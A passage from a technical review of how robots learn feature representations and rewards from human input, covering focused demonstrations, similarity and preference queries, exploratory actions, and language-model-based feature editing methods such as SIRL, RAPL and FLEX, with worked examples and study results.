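| Named the neglected feature | No | −0.017 |
| Gave no guidance | No | −0.018 |
| Showed its current behaviour | No | −0.016 |

Combining the named feature with the weighting did significantly better than the other two conditions (p < 0.001 for both), but the effect is small. The gain is about 2 per cent of the distance between the worst and best paths, and the gap between naming the feature and giving no guidance is about 4 per cent.

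Almost all of this gap depends on the weighting. Without it, naming the feature was no better than saying nothing. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183 for each), although naming the feature still did slightly better. Merker and colleagues argue that a robot could not justify using the weighting in the other conditions, because it could not know what the person was attending to. This is a fair defence for the new demonstrations, but lowering β for the neglected feature in the old ones requires only the diagnosis, so a robot could do that without telling the person anything. The study does not show how much this half of the weighting contributes.

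The explanations changed what people did. When the robot named a feature, most participants said they had emphasized it, whereas those who had only watched the robot often misjudged what was wrong. Participants also became less consistent about the other features, as the weighting assumes they will. In the task about distance to people, for example, the spread in distance to the laptop was more than three times as large as without guidance.

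However, participants interpreted the robot's request differently. Some took uncertainty about the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, and brought the mug closer than they had without guidance. Others kept it as far away as they could. The average distance to the named object therefore hardly changed, but the distances varied more between participants. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot should also show a picture of the behaviour it is requesting.

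Naming the feature did not make teaching noticeably easier. Workload scores were similar in all three conditions (p = 0.480). Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred to watch the robot first, and two preferred no guidance. Some who preferred to watch said it was easier to fix a path they could see.

The study also did not test whether the first half of ASQ, the variance test, can find a neglected feature in real people's demonstrations. The robot always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it, and the participants did not give the earlier demonstrations that had neglected it. The researchers also told everyone that all four features mattered, so the study could not show whether the robot's question distinguishes people who forgot the laptop from people who don't care about it. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether a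 feature matters, and request demonstrations only if it does.

### Comparisons instead of demonstrations

Asking for another demonstration makes the person repeat a task they already found difficult. *Asking Smarter Questions*, which the same researchers published in October 2026, uses the same diagnosis but has the robot show two paths and ask which one the person prefers.

The robot keeps what it learned about features that the person demonstrated well and discards what it learned about neglected ones. It assumes a weight near zero for features that a language model labels irrelevant, but comparisons can still change this. The robot then picks the pair of paths whose comparison should be most informative about the weights. These paths tend to differ in the neglected features, because the robot is most uncertain about those.

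In simulations of two tasks, normalized reward was on average 13.0% higher after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten, than with a standard method that treated all the earlier estimates as equally reliable. But if the robot mistook a well-demonstrated feature for a neglected one, it discarded a good estimate, and its reward was lower until the answers to new questions had replaced that estimate.

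In a study with another 12 people, correcting the earlier estimates and naming the neglected feature each improved the reward after ten questions (p < 0.001 for both), and each helped more when combined with the other. The researchers again gave the robot the correct diagnosis. Participants found the questions easier to answer when the robot named the feature, but one was unsure how much to prioritize it over the others. The same problem appeared in the simulations when the teacher had neglected only one feature and then judged paths by that feature alone. The reward improved over the first few questions and later got worse, because the teacher's answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

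Comparing paths was much less physically demanding than guiding the arm in the earlier study, with average scores of 3.8 and 31.7 (p = 0.002). Overall workload was also lower, at 17.4 against 24.2, but not significantly. The scores came from two different groups of people.

### When the neglected feature is not on the list

Both methods assume that the robot's list of candidate features already includes every feature the person cares about. The robot can't calculate the variance of a feature it doesn't measure, and the language model only removes features from the list.

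If a feature is missing, the variance test may lead the robot to ask a misleading question. Suppose a robot measures only the cup's tilt and its distance from a laptop, and the person cares only about keeping hot coffee away from herself. As she moves the cup around her body, its distance from the laptop varies widely. The language model labels this distance as relevant to carrying coffee, so the robot asks her to demonstrate how to handle the laptop. Her demonstration cannot teach the robot to keep the coffee away from her, because the robot does not measure the cup's distance from her.

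Situational confidence, β, could help here if the robot calculated it before the variance test. If a person neglects the laptop but keeps the cup upright, the tilt feature explains the demonstrations well, so β is high. If the person cares only about their own distance from the cup, neither feature explains the demonstrations, and β should be low unless one of the features happens to vary with that distance. A low β would be a reason to ask for feature traces instead of more demonstrations about the laptop. Merker and colleagues cite situational confidence as earlier work, but they did not test the two checks together.

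## Learning a representation from judgements of similarity and preference

Feature traces and requests for focused demonstrations only work if someone can say which feature is at issue. But a person who cannot say why she dislikes a motion can often still tell that two motions are alike in the ways that matter and a third is different. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used such judgements to teach a robot a whole representation at once, with a method called Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning (SIRL).

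### The three-way query

In a similarity query, a person picks the two most alike of three paths. People are better at relative judgements like this than at judging whether two paths are similar, which would also require each person to set their own threshold for "similar".

The question is not about which path is better, because preferences change more often than the features they depend on. Someone may want the robot to carry her favourite mug close to the table, in case it slips, but want it carried higher on a day when steam from her meal interferes with the robot's sensors. Height above the table matters on both days, so a robot that has learned to represent height can learn either preference.

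A neural network called an encoder turns each path into a short list of numbers, its encoding. Let d be the squared distance between two encodings. If the person pairs A with B and leaves out C, the training minimizes the triplet loss:

max(d(A,B) − d(A,C) + α, 0) + max(d(A,B) − d(B,C) + α, 0)

The loss is zero once A and B are closer to each other than either is to C, by at least the margin α.

Suppose A and B stay low and far from the laptop but go around opposite sides of the table. C follows nearly the same route as A, then swings over the laptop. An untrained encoder with a single output might give A, B and C the values 0, 2 and 1. The squared distance is 4 between A and B, and 1 for each of the other pairs. With a margin of 1, the loss is (4 − 1 + 1) + (4 − 1 + 1) = 8. If training changes the values to 0, 0.5 and 2, the squared distances become 0.25 for A and B, 4 for A and C, and 2.25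 for B and C, so the loss is 0.

The encoder cannot achieve a low loss by giving every path the same value, because each query would then add 2α to the loss. It has to preserve the differences that lead people to judge paths as dissimilar, but it can discard those that never affect their answers. Image-recognition researchers use similar losses, but a designer usually decides what counts as similar, for example by treating two altered copies of a photograph as a matching pair.

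### One encoding for many rewards

After this training, Bobu and colleagues freeze the encoder. To learn what a particular person wants, the robot shows her pairs of paths, asks which she prefers, and trains a small reward network on the encodings using the noisily rational model. The next person, or the same person on another day, gets a new reward network on top of the same encoder.

In the robot arm simulation, this reduced the reward network's input from 2,037 numbers per path to six. Preference answers also cannot change a frozen encoder, so a coincidence in one person's answers cannot damage the representation for everyone else. The drawback is that the six numbers are unlabelled. A person who teaches a feature by traces at least knows which feature the robot is supposed to have learned, but nobody can tell from looking at an encoding whether it includes the laptop.

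### Simulations on a grid and an arm

Bobu and colleagues first used simulated teachers. In the simpler task, a robot crossed a five-by-five grid containing a laptop and two obstacles. The teacher judged paths by the distance to each object and by the robot's final angle. In the other task, an arm with seven joints moved over a table near a laptop and a person. Here the teacher judged paths by height above the table, the tilt of the hand, and closeness to the laptop and to the person.

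They compared SIRL with four other ways of getting an encoder:

- Self-supervised learning, which uses no human input. The network (a variational autoencoder) learns to compress paths and reconstruct them.
- Multi-task learning, which trains reward networks for 10 or 50 simulated people on their preferences. These networks share their first layers, which become the encoder.
- Learning from the preferences of one ideal person who weighs all the features equally.
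- A network with random weights, which has learned nothing but has also picked up no spurious correlations.

SIRL and the preference-based methods received the same number of queries, from 100 to 1,000. The researchers then measured how well a linear formula could recover the four true features from each encoding. They also trained reward networks for 20 new preferences, using 10 to 190 comparisons each, and tested them on unseen comparisons.

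On the grid, SIRL's encodings predicted the true features better than any alternative's, and 100 queries gave rewards about as accurate as 1,000 did. On the arm, SIRL's rewards with 100 queries were no better than those built on a random network, but with more queries they became more accurate than every alternative's. With 1,000 queries, SIRL gave the most accurate rewards in both tasks.

The random network often did better than encoders trained on preferences. Bobu and colleagues suggest that those encoders had learned features that merely correlated with the preferences in the training data. Tien and colleagues found the same problem, called causal confusion, in learned rewards. Multi-task learning also had to divide its queries among people. With 1,000 queries, 50 people can answer only 20 each, while 10 people can answer 100 each but cover fewer preferences. Similarity queries avoid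 this trade-off because they are not tied to any one preference.

Starting SIRL from the self-supervised encoder helped on the grid but hurt on the arm, which had far more raw inputs, many of them highly correlated. Learning to reconstruct all of these inputs apparently prepared the encoder poorly for finding the four that mattered.

These simulations show what a robot can learn from similarity queries when the answers are perfect. The simulated teacher calculated the four true features for each path and picked the closest pair, which no person can do.

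### Why the effect was smaller with people

Ten people, most with a technical background, then answered queries about the simulated arm. Bobu and colleagues removed the simulated person from the scene, which left two features, height above the table and closeness to the laptop. Each participant answered 100 similarity queries, and the researchers trained one shared encoder on all 1,000 answers. Each participant then received a scenario, such as a kitchen full of smoke in which the robot should stay high above the table, and answered 100 preference queries with it in mind.

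The only baseline for this encoder was a random network, the best realistic alternative in the simulations. SIRL's encodings were about twice as predictive of the two true features as the random network's (p < 0.0001), and rewards built on them were more accurate.

| Source of the preferences | Evidence that SIRL's rewards were better | Share of variation in accuracy due to the encoder |
|---|---|---|
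| The participants | p = 0.0246 | About 25% |
| Each participant in turn, with an encoder trained on the other nine | p = 0.0427 | About 21% |
| Simulated people | p < 0.001 | About 47% |

The last column follows from the reported test statistics. The second row matters most for a commercial robot, because it suggests that a new owner could benefit from other people's earlier similarity judgements. The last row suggests that noise in the participants' preference answers hid some of the encoder's advantage.

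Even so, Bobu and colleagues say the effect was much smaller than in simulation. One reason was that participants saw three-dimensional paths on a flat screen, and some judged the same paths differently after rotating the view. Participants also took longer to answer some queries than others, so some queries were probably much harder.

The other, more fundamental reason is that some participants struggled to weigh the two features against each other. Suppose three paths have these values for closeness to the laptop and closeness to the person: P (0.2, 0.5), Q (0.2, 0.9) and R (0.6, 0.5). P differs from Q only in closeness to the person, and from R only in closeness to the laptop, by 0.4 each time. Someone worried about hot coffee will pair P with R, and someone worried about the laptop will pair P with Q. Their answers reveal their preferences even though they haven't stated any. If most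 of the answers came from the first person, the encoder would learn to shrink differences in closeness to the laptop, which would make the second person's reward harder to learn.

Bobu and colleagues accept that answers to similarity queries may partly reflect preferences. They found that SIRL did slightly better for the six participants whose scenarios involved both features, which may mean that the encoder had blended those features.

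The method is motivated by situations in which nobody can name the features, but the study does not test it in one. The researchers described both features to the participants before the first query, and they acknowledge that they almost "engineered" the participants' representations. A harder test would recruit people who already live with a robot and have their own ideas about what matters.

### Adjusting a vision encoder with preferences

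SIRL's encoder received exact positions and orientations, but a robot in a home may have only camera images. In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) therefore built their method, Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), on an existing vision encoder trained on a large collection of photographs. Such an encoder responds to colours, shapes and backgrounds, most of which are irrelevant to any one task. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) extended RAPL from simulated teachers to people and physical robots.

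The usual approach trains a network to predict a reward directly from images, using people's preferences. This takes a lot of feedback, and in the physical experiments collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day. RAPL spends all of the feedback on the encoder and then builds the reward by a fixed formula:

1. A person ranks three videos of the robot from best to worst.
2. The best video becomes the reference. Training adjusts the encoder so that the second-best video is closer to the reference than the worst one is.
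3. The robot compares its own behaviour with a video of preferred behaviour, frame by frame, using the adjusted encoder. The closer the match, the higher the reward.

In the second step, let d₂ and d₃ be the distances from the best video to the second-best and the worst. The model gives the person's ranking the probability

exp(−d₂) / (exp(−d₂) + exp(−d₃))

For example, distances of 1 and 3 give a probability of 0.88, and equal distances give 0.5. Training adjusts the encoder to make the observed rankings as probable as possible. In the simulations, training changed only the network's last layer, which outputs 32 numbers for each image.

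The distance between two videos comes from optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. Suppose each video has two frames and the encoder turns each frame into a single number, giving 0 and 3 for the robot's video and 0 and 1 for the preferred one. The best matching pairs 0 with 0 and 3 with 1. Each frame has weight ½, and its reward is minus that weight times the distance to its match, so the robot's first frame gets 0 and its second gets −½ × 2 = −1. The robot therefore learns which part of its motion went wrong as well as how good the whole motion was.

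### How many human labels RAPL saves

In one simulation, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together rather than one at a time. With RAPL's reward, learned from 150 rankings by a simulated teacher, the arm succeeded in about 70 per cent of trials, about as often as with the true reward. The success rate fell with less feedback, to about 65 per cent with 100 rankings, 58 per cent with 50 and 45 per cent with 25.

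A reward network trained directly on the same 150 rankings reached no more than about 10 per cent, and doubling its data helped only slightly. The image regions that most influenced this network included the arm and the background, while RAPL's encoder responded mainly to the objects and the goal. RAPL's reward also used ten expert demonstrations, which gave it an advantage. But rewards that used optimal transport with unadjusted encoders did no better than the reward network, so most of RAPL's improvement came from adjusting the encoder. In a simpler two-dimensional environment, direct reward learning was competitive with RAPL.

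For the physical tests, Tian and colleagues trained an arm on 100 demonstrations of each task, covering several ways of doing it, then asked for 20 rankings of the arm's behaviour. RAPL used these to generate 200 artificial rankings, which trained the arm to favour the preferred behaviour. Each score below is the fraction of 15 trials in which the arm did what the person wanted.

| Preferred behaviour | Before | 100 human rankings | RAPL, 20 human rankings | Direct reward learning, 20 | Direct reward learning, 60 |
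|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup by its handle | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hold a fork by its handle and put it gently in a bowl | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Hold a bag of chips by its edges | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Tian and colleagues describe this as a fivefold reduction in rankings, because RAPL with 20 rankings performed comparably to training on 100. Both averaged 0.67, but RAPL did clearly worse on the fork task and led by only one or two trials on each of the other two. The evidence for RAPL over direct reward learning is stronger, since RAPL did better on every task with a third of the rankings.

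### Whether preferences belong in the representation

RAPL trains its representation on preferences, which SIRL tries to keep out of its representation's training data. RAPL's encoder only has to serve the preference it was trained on, so it can ignore everything else. It need not separate two behaviours that are equally bad for different reasons, such as carrying coffee over the laptop and carrying it past someone's face. If the robot's next owner minds only one of these, the representation may lack the distinction she needs. SIRL collects judgements about such differences directly, but it needs hundreds of queries before it has learned anything about what a particular person wants.

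This also helps to explain why preferences were poor training data for encoders in SIRL's simulations but good in RAPL's. Bobu and colleagues tested their encoders on 20 new preferences, while Tian and colleagues tested each encoder on the same preference it was trained on. Tian and colleagues successfully transferred an encoder from one simulated robot arm to a different model, but the preference stayed the same. RAPL also began with an encoder that could already recognize objects. Neither group compared its method with the other's.

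*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (July 2026) trains a shared encoder on behaviour recorded from all users, without preference labels or similarity queries. It then freezes the encoder and uses preference labels to fit a separate reward for each group of users. The encoder is shared because each person's labels are too few and too noisy to train one alone. Unlike answers to similarity queries, unlabelled behaviour does not indicate which features the encoder should preserve, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

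Another option is to use a pretrained encoder without changing it. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an encoder trained on videos of everyday human activities. A person compared a few pairs of robot videos, and the method copied these preferences to thousands of other pairs that the encoder represented as similar. With five human labels, a physical arm lifted a banana in 8 of 10 trials, and with ten labels it opened a drawer in 7 of 10. When trained on the human labels alone, it succeeded in 5 of 10 trials on each task.

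These tasks required the robot to complete an action, and a general video encoder can probably tell a lifted banana from one still on the table. Tian and colleagues' tasks depended on how the robot held things, and unadjusted encoders did much worse on them. With one such encoder, R3M, the arm scored 0.0 on the fork task and 0.1 on the chips task, lower than before training. Luu and colleagues warn that any bias in the pretrained network may pass into the reward, and their method has no step for a person to correct it.

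### Learning from what people explore

Similarity queries are also tedious. A person who wants to customize her robot first has to answer questions that don't immediately help her. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) argue in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* that people have little motivation to answer such questions, but that they produce usable data while looking for behaviours they like.

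Twenty-five participants designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helps to find lost items. They chose videos for its screen, sounds and head movements to show, for example, that the robot was searching or had found something. The search tool displayed up to 100 options at a time, and participants tried out the ones that looked interesting on the robot. Each participant made about 73 of these choices, taking an average of 9 seconds per choice, compared with 27 seconds to pick their favourite of three options.

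The method, CLEA, divides each set of options into those the person tried and those she ignored. It then forms triplets from two options in one group and one in the other, so nobody has to answer similarity queries. It trains an encoder on these triplets with the same kind of loss as SIRL.

To test the encoders, the researchers recruited 42 new people to rank behaviours and trained a reward for each person on 70 per cent of their data. The table shows how often each reward predicted that person's remaining choices. CLEA here includes a self-supervised loss. The alternative learned each person's reward directly from the raw data.

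| Type of behaviour | CLEA | Directly from raw data |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 97.3% | 93.8% |
| Sounds | 94.0% | 90.2% |
| Head movements | 97.1% | 56.9% |

For videos and sounds, this version of CLEA also beat encoders trained without human input. For head movements, it did no better than a random network, so the largest gap in the table reflects the weakness of learning from raw data more than the value of people's exploration.

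The self-supervised loss did not always help in other tests. It trains the encoder to give similar movements similar encodings, but a gesture that conveys fear can have nearly the same joint positions as one that conveys excitement. CLEA is meant to separate such gestures, so the two losses can work against each other.

Exploration is less precise evidence than an answer to a similarity query. Two sounds that someone ignored may have nothing else in common, yet the loss pulls their encodings together. What people try also depends partly on what they like, so the data mix relevance with preference. Many exploratory choices seemed unrelated to the person's own taste but still helped to predict what other people liked. Dennler and colleagues expect the method to work less well with people who already know their robot and have stopped exploring. The method also needs behaviours that people can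 assess quickly, which is easier for a sound or a picture than for the path of a robot arm.

### Showing people behaviours they can tell apart

More recent work addresses the difficulty SIRL's participants had in comparing paths. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) takes a learned representation as given and chooses which behaviours to show people. Some earlier methods choose behaviours whose ranking would be most informative, but the behaviours shown do not visibly improve as the robot learns. Others search close to the best behaviour found so far and end up showing people options that look almost the same.

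The new algorithm, CMA-ES-IG, samples many candidates around its current best guess, clusters them by their encodings, and shows the person the centre of each cluster. She ranks these, and the search moves towards the ones she ranked highest. In a study, 14 people taught a robot arm to hand over objects and a small robot to make expressive gestures. They rated CMA-ES-IG easier to use than the same search without clustering (5.50 against 4.87 on a scale from 0 to 8, p = 0.016) and preferred it overall to both earlier approaches.

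The same idea could make similarity queries easier, but CMA-ES-IG assumes that behaviours with distant encodings will look different to a person. This is only true if the robot's representation already resembles hers, which a robot that is still learning its representation cannot rely on. Bobu and colleagues had suggested that the robot work in rounds, choosing each batch of similarity queries using its current estimate of the important features and improving that estimate with the answers. The first batch would be as hard to answer as the ones in their study, but later batches could concentrate on one or two features at a time.

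## Editing the robot's features in plain language

Someone who can say what bothers her about a robot's motion should not have to answer a hundred similarity queries or guide the arm through ten traces. She can say "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", and a large language model can turn the sentence into a feature that a program can compute. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* introduced the Flexible Feature Editing Pipeline (FLEX) in October 2026. FLEX adds features this way and also widens or removes features the robot already has. All the FLEX experiments used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so their results depend on that model as well as on the method.

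### From one sentence to a new feature list

Suppose the robot's list contains a feature for closeness to a wooden bowl, left over from an earlier correction, and nothing about the laptop. After the person's sentence, FLEX edits the list in three steps:

1. It adds what is missing. GPT-4o receives a description of the scene, the task, the corrections so far and the current list. It returns the name of one new feature, here closeness to the laptop, or the words "NO NEW FEATURE" if the list already covers the correction. A second prompt returns Python code that calculates the feature from the robot's path.
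2. It generalizes what is too narrow. GPT-4o returns a sentence or two about the purpose of the correction, for example that spilled coffee would damage electronic devices. Then, for each feature, it returns either "NO CHANGE" or a broader name. The laptop feature becomes closeness to electronic objects, and new code replaces the old.
3. It masks what is irrelevant. For each feature in turn, GPT-4o returns 1 if the reward needs it and 0 if not. The bowl gets a 0 and leaves the list. Asking about one feature at a time gave more consistent results than asking about the whole list at once.

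The feature in the prompt's example is simple code that adds up how far the robot's hand intrudes into a margin of 0.4 around an object. If three successive distances from the object are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the total is 0 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. The code finds the laptop by looking up every object with the property "laptop". Generalizing the feature changes that word to "electronic", which the scene description also lists as a property of the phone, so the feature will work when there is a phone on the table and no laptop.

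The order matters because the robot cannot generalize a feature before adding it, and because masking should apply to features in their final form. Suppose the list has a laptop feature and the person says "Don't spill on my phone too." If masking came first, GPT-4o might remove the laptop feature as irrelevant to phones before the robot could generalize it. In any other order, the robot would have to repeat some steps to get a consistent list.

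FLEX learns the weights from demonstrations only after these steps. If the demonstrated paths bend around the laptop when a shorter path would have crossed it, the robot learns a penalty on closeness to electronics, because that penalty makes the demonstrations more probable. Someone who wanted the cup near the laptop could use the same feature, and her demonstrations would give its weight the opposite sign.

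### Methods that make one kind of edit

Each of the three edits has a forerunner. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, presented ALGAE, which adds features. It needs no spoken correction, because it compares what the robot would do with what the person demonstrated:

1. The robot learns weights for its current features and plans its best path.
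2. GPT-4o receives this path, the demonstration and a description of the task, and names one feature that explains the difference.
3. GPT-4o writes code for the feature, and the robot adds it to the list.
4. The robot relearns the weights and plans again. If the new path is close enough to the demonstration, the loop stops. Otherwise it starts again.

In one test, a simulated arm carrying coffee had no feature for the laptop. After the researchers moved the laptop, ALGAE's normalized reward averaged 0.93. The average was 0.54 when GPT-4o proposed all the features at once without seeing the two paths, and 0.61 when it also proposed the weights. A reward learned from the raw measurements scored 0.38, no better than choosing a path at random. The lists GPT-4o proposed without seeing the paths tended to include many irrelevant features.

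ALGAE did not always do better than the prompt that also proposed weights. When the missing feature was closeness to a person, both scored 0.53 after the objects moved. The experiments used the true features to decide when the loop should stop, which a robot in a home could not do. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could decide instead.

*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) introduces language-guided state abstraction (LGA), which removes irrelevant features for robots that imitate demonstrations without learning a reward. A person describes the task, for example picking up something to drink water out of. GPT-4 selects the relevant objects and colours from a list of what is in the scene, and the robot learns from an image that shows only those objects. Eighteen people also made the selection themselves, from 29 kinds of object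 and 81 colours and textures. They took significantly less time to correct GPT-4's selection than to start from nothing (p < 0.001), and the robots learned about equally well either way.

LGA loses an input completely if GPT-4 wrongly leaves it out. *Masked IRL* instead discourages the reward from depending on inputs that GPT-4o marks as irrelevant to an instruction. Hwang and colleagues add random noise to these inputs one at a time and penalize any change in the reward. Suppose the instruction is "Stay away from the laptop", and shifting the person's recorded position raises the reward from 1.2 to 1.5. Training then adds a penalty proportional to the difference, 0.3. If GPT-4o was wrong and the person's position does matter, strong evidence in the demonstrations can still outweigh the penalty.

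GPT-4o made many such mistakes, and more when the instructions were vague. To clarify an instruction like "Stay away", Hwang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points and asked it what the person meant. The right meaning was among its answers 76.4% of the time.

| Instruction | Share of inputs marked relevant that really were | Share of relevant inputs that GPT-4o marked |
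|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

Clarifying an instruction mostly helped GPT-4o leave out irrelevant inputs. GPT-4o still missed about one relevant input in eight, and a method that deletes inputs would have removed these permanently.

The third forerunner, *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), generalizes by changing how the robot classifies new objects, without changing its features or weights. Suppose a person has taught a robot to pack a paintbrush for an art class. GPT-4o compares her demonstrations with ordinary paths and returns a purpose, "pack art supplies". When the robot later finds modelling clay, GPT-4o matches it to the paintbrush, and the robot applies the old reward to it. The robot ignores a toothbrush, which has a similar name, and a scrubber, which looks similar, because neither serves that purpose.

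In simulations with over 50 new objects, GIFT's rewards identified the better of two paths more often than the next-best method's. The improvement was 7% on two simpler tasks and 20% on two harder ones. But the result depends on how broadly GPT-4o states the purpose. For example, modelling clay belongs with art supplies but not with painting supplies. Amin and colleagues warn that language models may vary unpredictably in how broadly they state a purpose. FLEX has the same risk, since its second step also starts from an inferred purpose.

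### When one correction needs several edits

The FLEX researchers used a nine-by-nine grid to test whether a robot needs all three edits. In one version, the robot had to avoid a stove and a kettle but could ignore a fridge. In the other, it had to avoid lava and a swamp but could ignore a meadow. Each of the seven scenarios began with a faulty feature list and required a different combination of edits.

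In the kitchen, the correction was always "Don't burn yourself on the stove." In the scenario that called for all three edits, the robot's feature list contained only the goal and the fridge. The robot had to add a stove feature, generalize it to heat sources so that it also covered the kettle, and mask the fridge.

The researchers compared FLEX with ALGAE, with a method that lists every feature GPT-4o can generate and then masks the irrelevant ones, and with an unstructured prompt that asks for a complete new feature list in one step. All four used GPT-4o. The scores are normalized rewards.

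| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | Masking only | Unstructured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalize | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalize | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

ALGAE and the masking method did well when the robot needed only the edit each was designed for, and usually much worse otherwise. The unstructured prompt was inconsistent, scoring 0.99 when the robot had to add one feature and mask another but only 0.64 when it just had to add one. The test suits FLEX because the researchers built the scenarios around its three operations. A newer language model might handle the unstructured prompt better and narrow its gap with FLEX, but the researchers did not try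 one.

GPT-4o sometimes made wrong edits. When the researchers ran each operation separately 105 times, the output was wrong in 8.6% of trials for adding, 5.7% for generalizing and 3.8% for masking. If these errors were independent, about 17% of corrections would involve at least one. The rewards were still high, probably because some errors do little harm. For example, masking may remove an unnecessary feature, or the demonstrations may give it a weight near zero.

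### Five corrections in a row

A feature list can be wrong for a long time before anyone notices. The researchers therefore also gave a simulated arm series of five corrections, and changed the objects on the table between them. The arm carried coffee past electronics, a lit candle past flammable objects, or a bowling ball past fragile ones. This is the coffee series:

| On the table | Correction | Edit needed |
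|---|---|---|
| A bowl | "Go near the bowl." | Add the bowl |
| A bowl and a laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop." | Add the laptop |
| A bowl overlapping the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now" | Mask the bowl |
| A phone overlapping the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop." | None |
| A phone | "Don't spill on my phone too" | Generalize the laptop to electronics |

The first correction is a mistake, because the person does not actually care about the bowl. The mistake does no harm until the bowl and the laptop overlap, when one feature pulls the cup in and the other pushes it away. In the fourth stage, the robot avoids the phone only because the phone is next to the laptop. The person sees the right behaviour and has no reason to correct it, as in the old room of the coffee example.

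After each correction, the researchers tested the robot's features on all five stages. FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it. This suggests that in the coffee series it often generalized from the laptop to electronics before any phone appeared. The other methods needed more corrections, and their rewards then got worse because they had collected features that suited only an earlier arrangement of the table.

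Twelve people, five with little or no experience with robots, then typed their own corrections for these series. Each person used FLEX, ALGAE and the masking method, each on a different task. At every stage they watched the robot's current path and a target path, and told the robot what to change.

FLEX received the highest average rating on all five scales. Participants rated it significantly higher than ALGAE for understanding their intent (p = 0.006), doing the task as they wanted (p = 0.035) and not changing things they had been happy with (p = 0.047). They rated it significantly higher than the masking method only for understanding their intent (p = 0.031). The differences in ease of use and collaboration were not significant in either comparison.

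The participants watched a simulator because some of the other methods made the arm move erratically. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with experts' demonstrations on a physical arm, and FLEX again learned the right reward by the end of the series. FLEX could therefore learn from real people's wording, but nobody has yet used it to correct a physical robot and watched the robot respond. Participants also didn't have to work out what the robot should have done, which is a hard part of the job, because the target path showed them.

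### Preferences that common sense does not predict

The preferences in these tests were ordinary, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, and its developers say that it fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. If someone wants the arm to stay away from a bowl her grandmother made, GPT-4o can easily add a feature for the bowl. But it may generalize that feature to all dishware, which would make the robot take detours around every plate in the kitchen.

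*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) extends LGA to preferences that the person has not mentioned. The method looks for two demonstrations that differ in a way the instruction does not explain. For example, someone throwing away a can may go straight to the bin in one room and take a detour around a laptop in another. GPT-4 proposes reasons for the difference and gives each a probability. If one reason is clearly the most likely, the robot adopts it; otherwise, it asks the person.

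The method measures this uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when the probability is more evenly spread. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of about 0.39, and three equal probabilities have an entropy of 1.10. With a threshold of 0.8, the robot would ask only in the second case. This works for a request like "pick up my favorite object", where GPT-4 has no information that makes one answer more likely. It works less well when an unusual preference has an ordinary explanation. If GPT-4 gives that explanation a probability of 0.9, the robot never asks, much as the common-sense filter in ASQ prevents questions about features that few people care about.

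### Corrections that say how much

Some corrections concern weights as well as features. If a person says "Stay even further away from the laptop" and the robot already has a laptop feature, she wants a larger penalty for being near the laptop rather than a change to the feature list. FLEX assumes that her words depend only on which features matter, so it loses the information in "even further" and learns the size of the penalty only from the demonstrations.

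Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, use this information by combining what a person says with a physical correction she makes at the same time. One call to a language model marks the features she is talking about. A second call suggests how far each weight should move, μ, and how confident the robot should be in that suggestion. The update for feature i is

new θᵢ = θᵢ + (σᵢ² ΔΦᵢ + μᵢ) / (Λᵢσᵢ² + 1)

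Here ΔΦᵢ is the change that the push made to the feature. The number σᵢ² is small when the language model's confidence is high. Λᵢ is small for features the person mentioned and large for the others, whose weights therefore stay almost fixed.

In the coffee example, suppose the robot measures closeness to both the laptop and the person. Her push lowers closeness to the laptop by 0.4 and to the person by 0.8, and the standard rule changes the two reward weights by the same amounts, −0.4 and −0.8. Suppose she also says "Even further away from me!" For closeness to the person, let Λ = 1 and μ = −1. If the language model's estimate has low uncertainty (σ² = 0.1), the weight changes by −0.98. If the uncertainty is high (σ² = 10), it changes by −0.82, close to the −0.8 from the push alone. For closeness to the laptop, which she did not intend to correct, let Λ = 100, μ = 0 and σ² = 10. That weight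 then changes by only −0.004 instead of −0.4.

Abi Nader and colleagues tested this with 15 people who corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel while speaking. The combined method learned weights closer to the true ones than steering alone (p = 0.040) or the language model's suggestions alone (p = 0.015). Participants also preferred it to both alternatives, although they did not find it significantly easier to use. In an earlier test with a robot arm, each spoken correction took roughly three to six seconds to process, mostly for recording, transcription and the two calls to the language model.

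QuickLAP works with a fixed list of features, so it cannot add one for a phone or remove one for a bowl. FLEX can add and remove features but cannot act on an instruction like "even further". The two methods would complement each other, but neither paper tests them together.

### What the words and labels leave out

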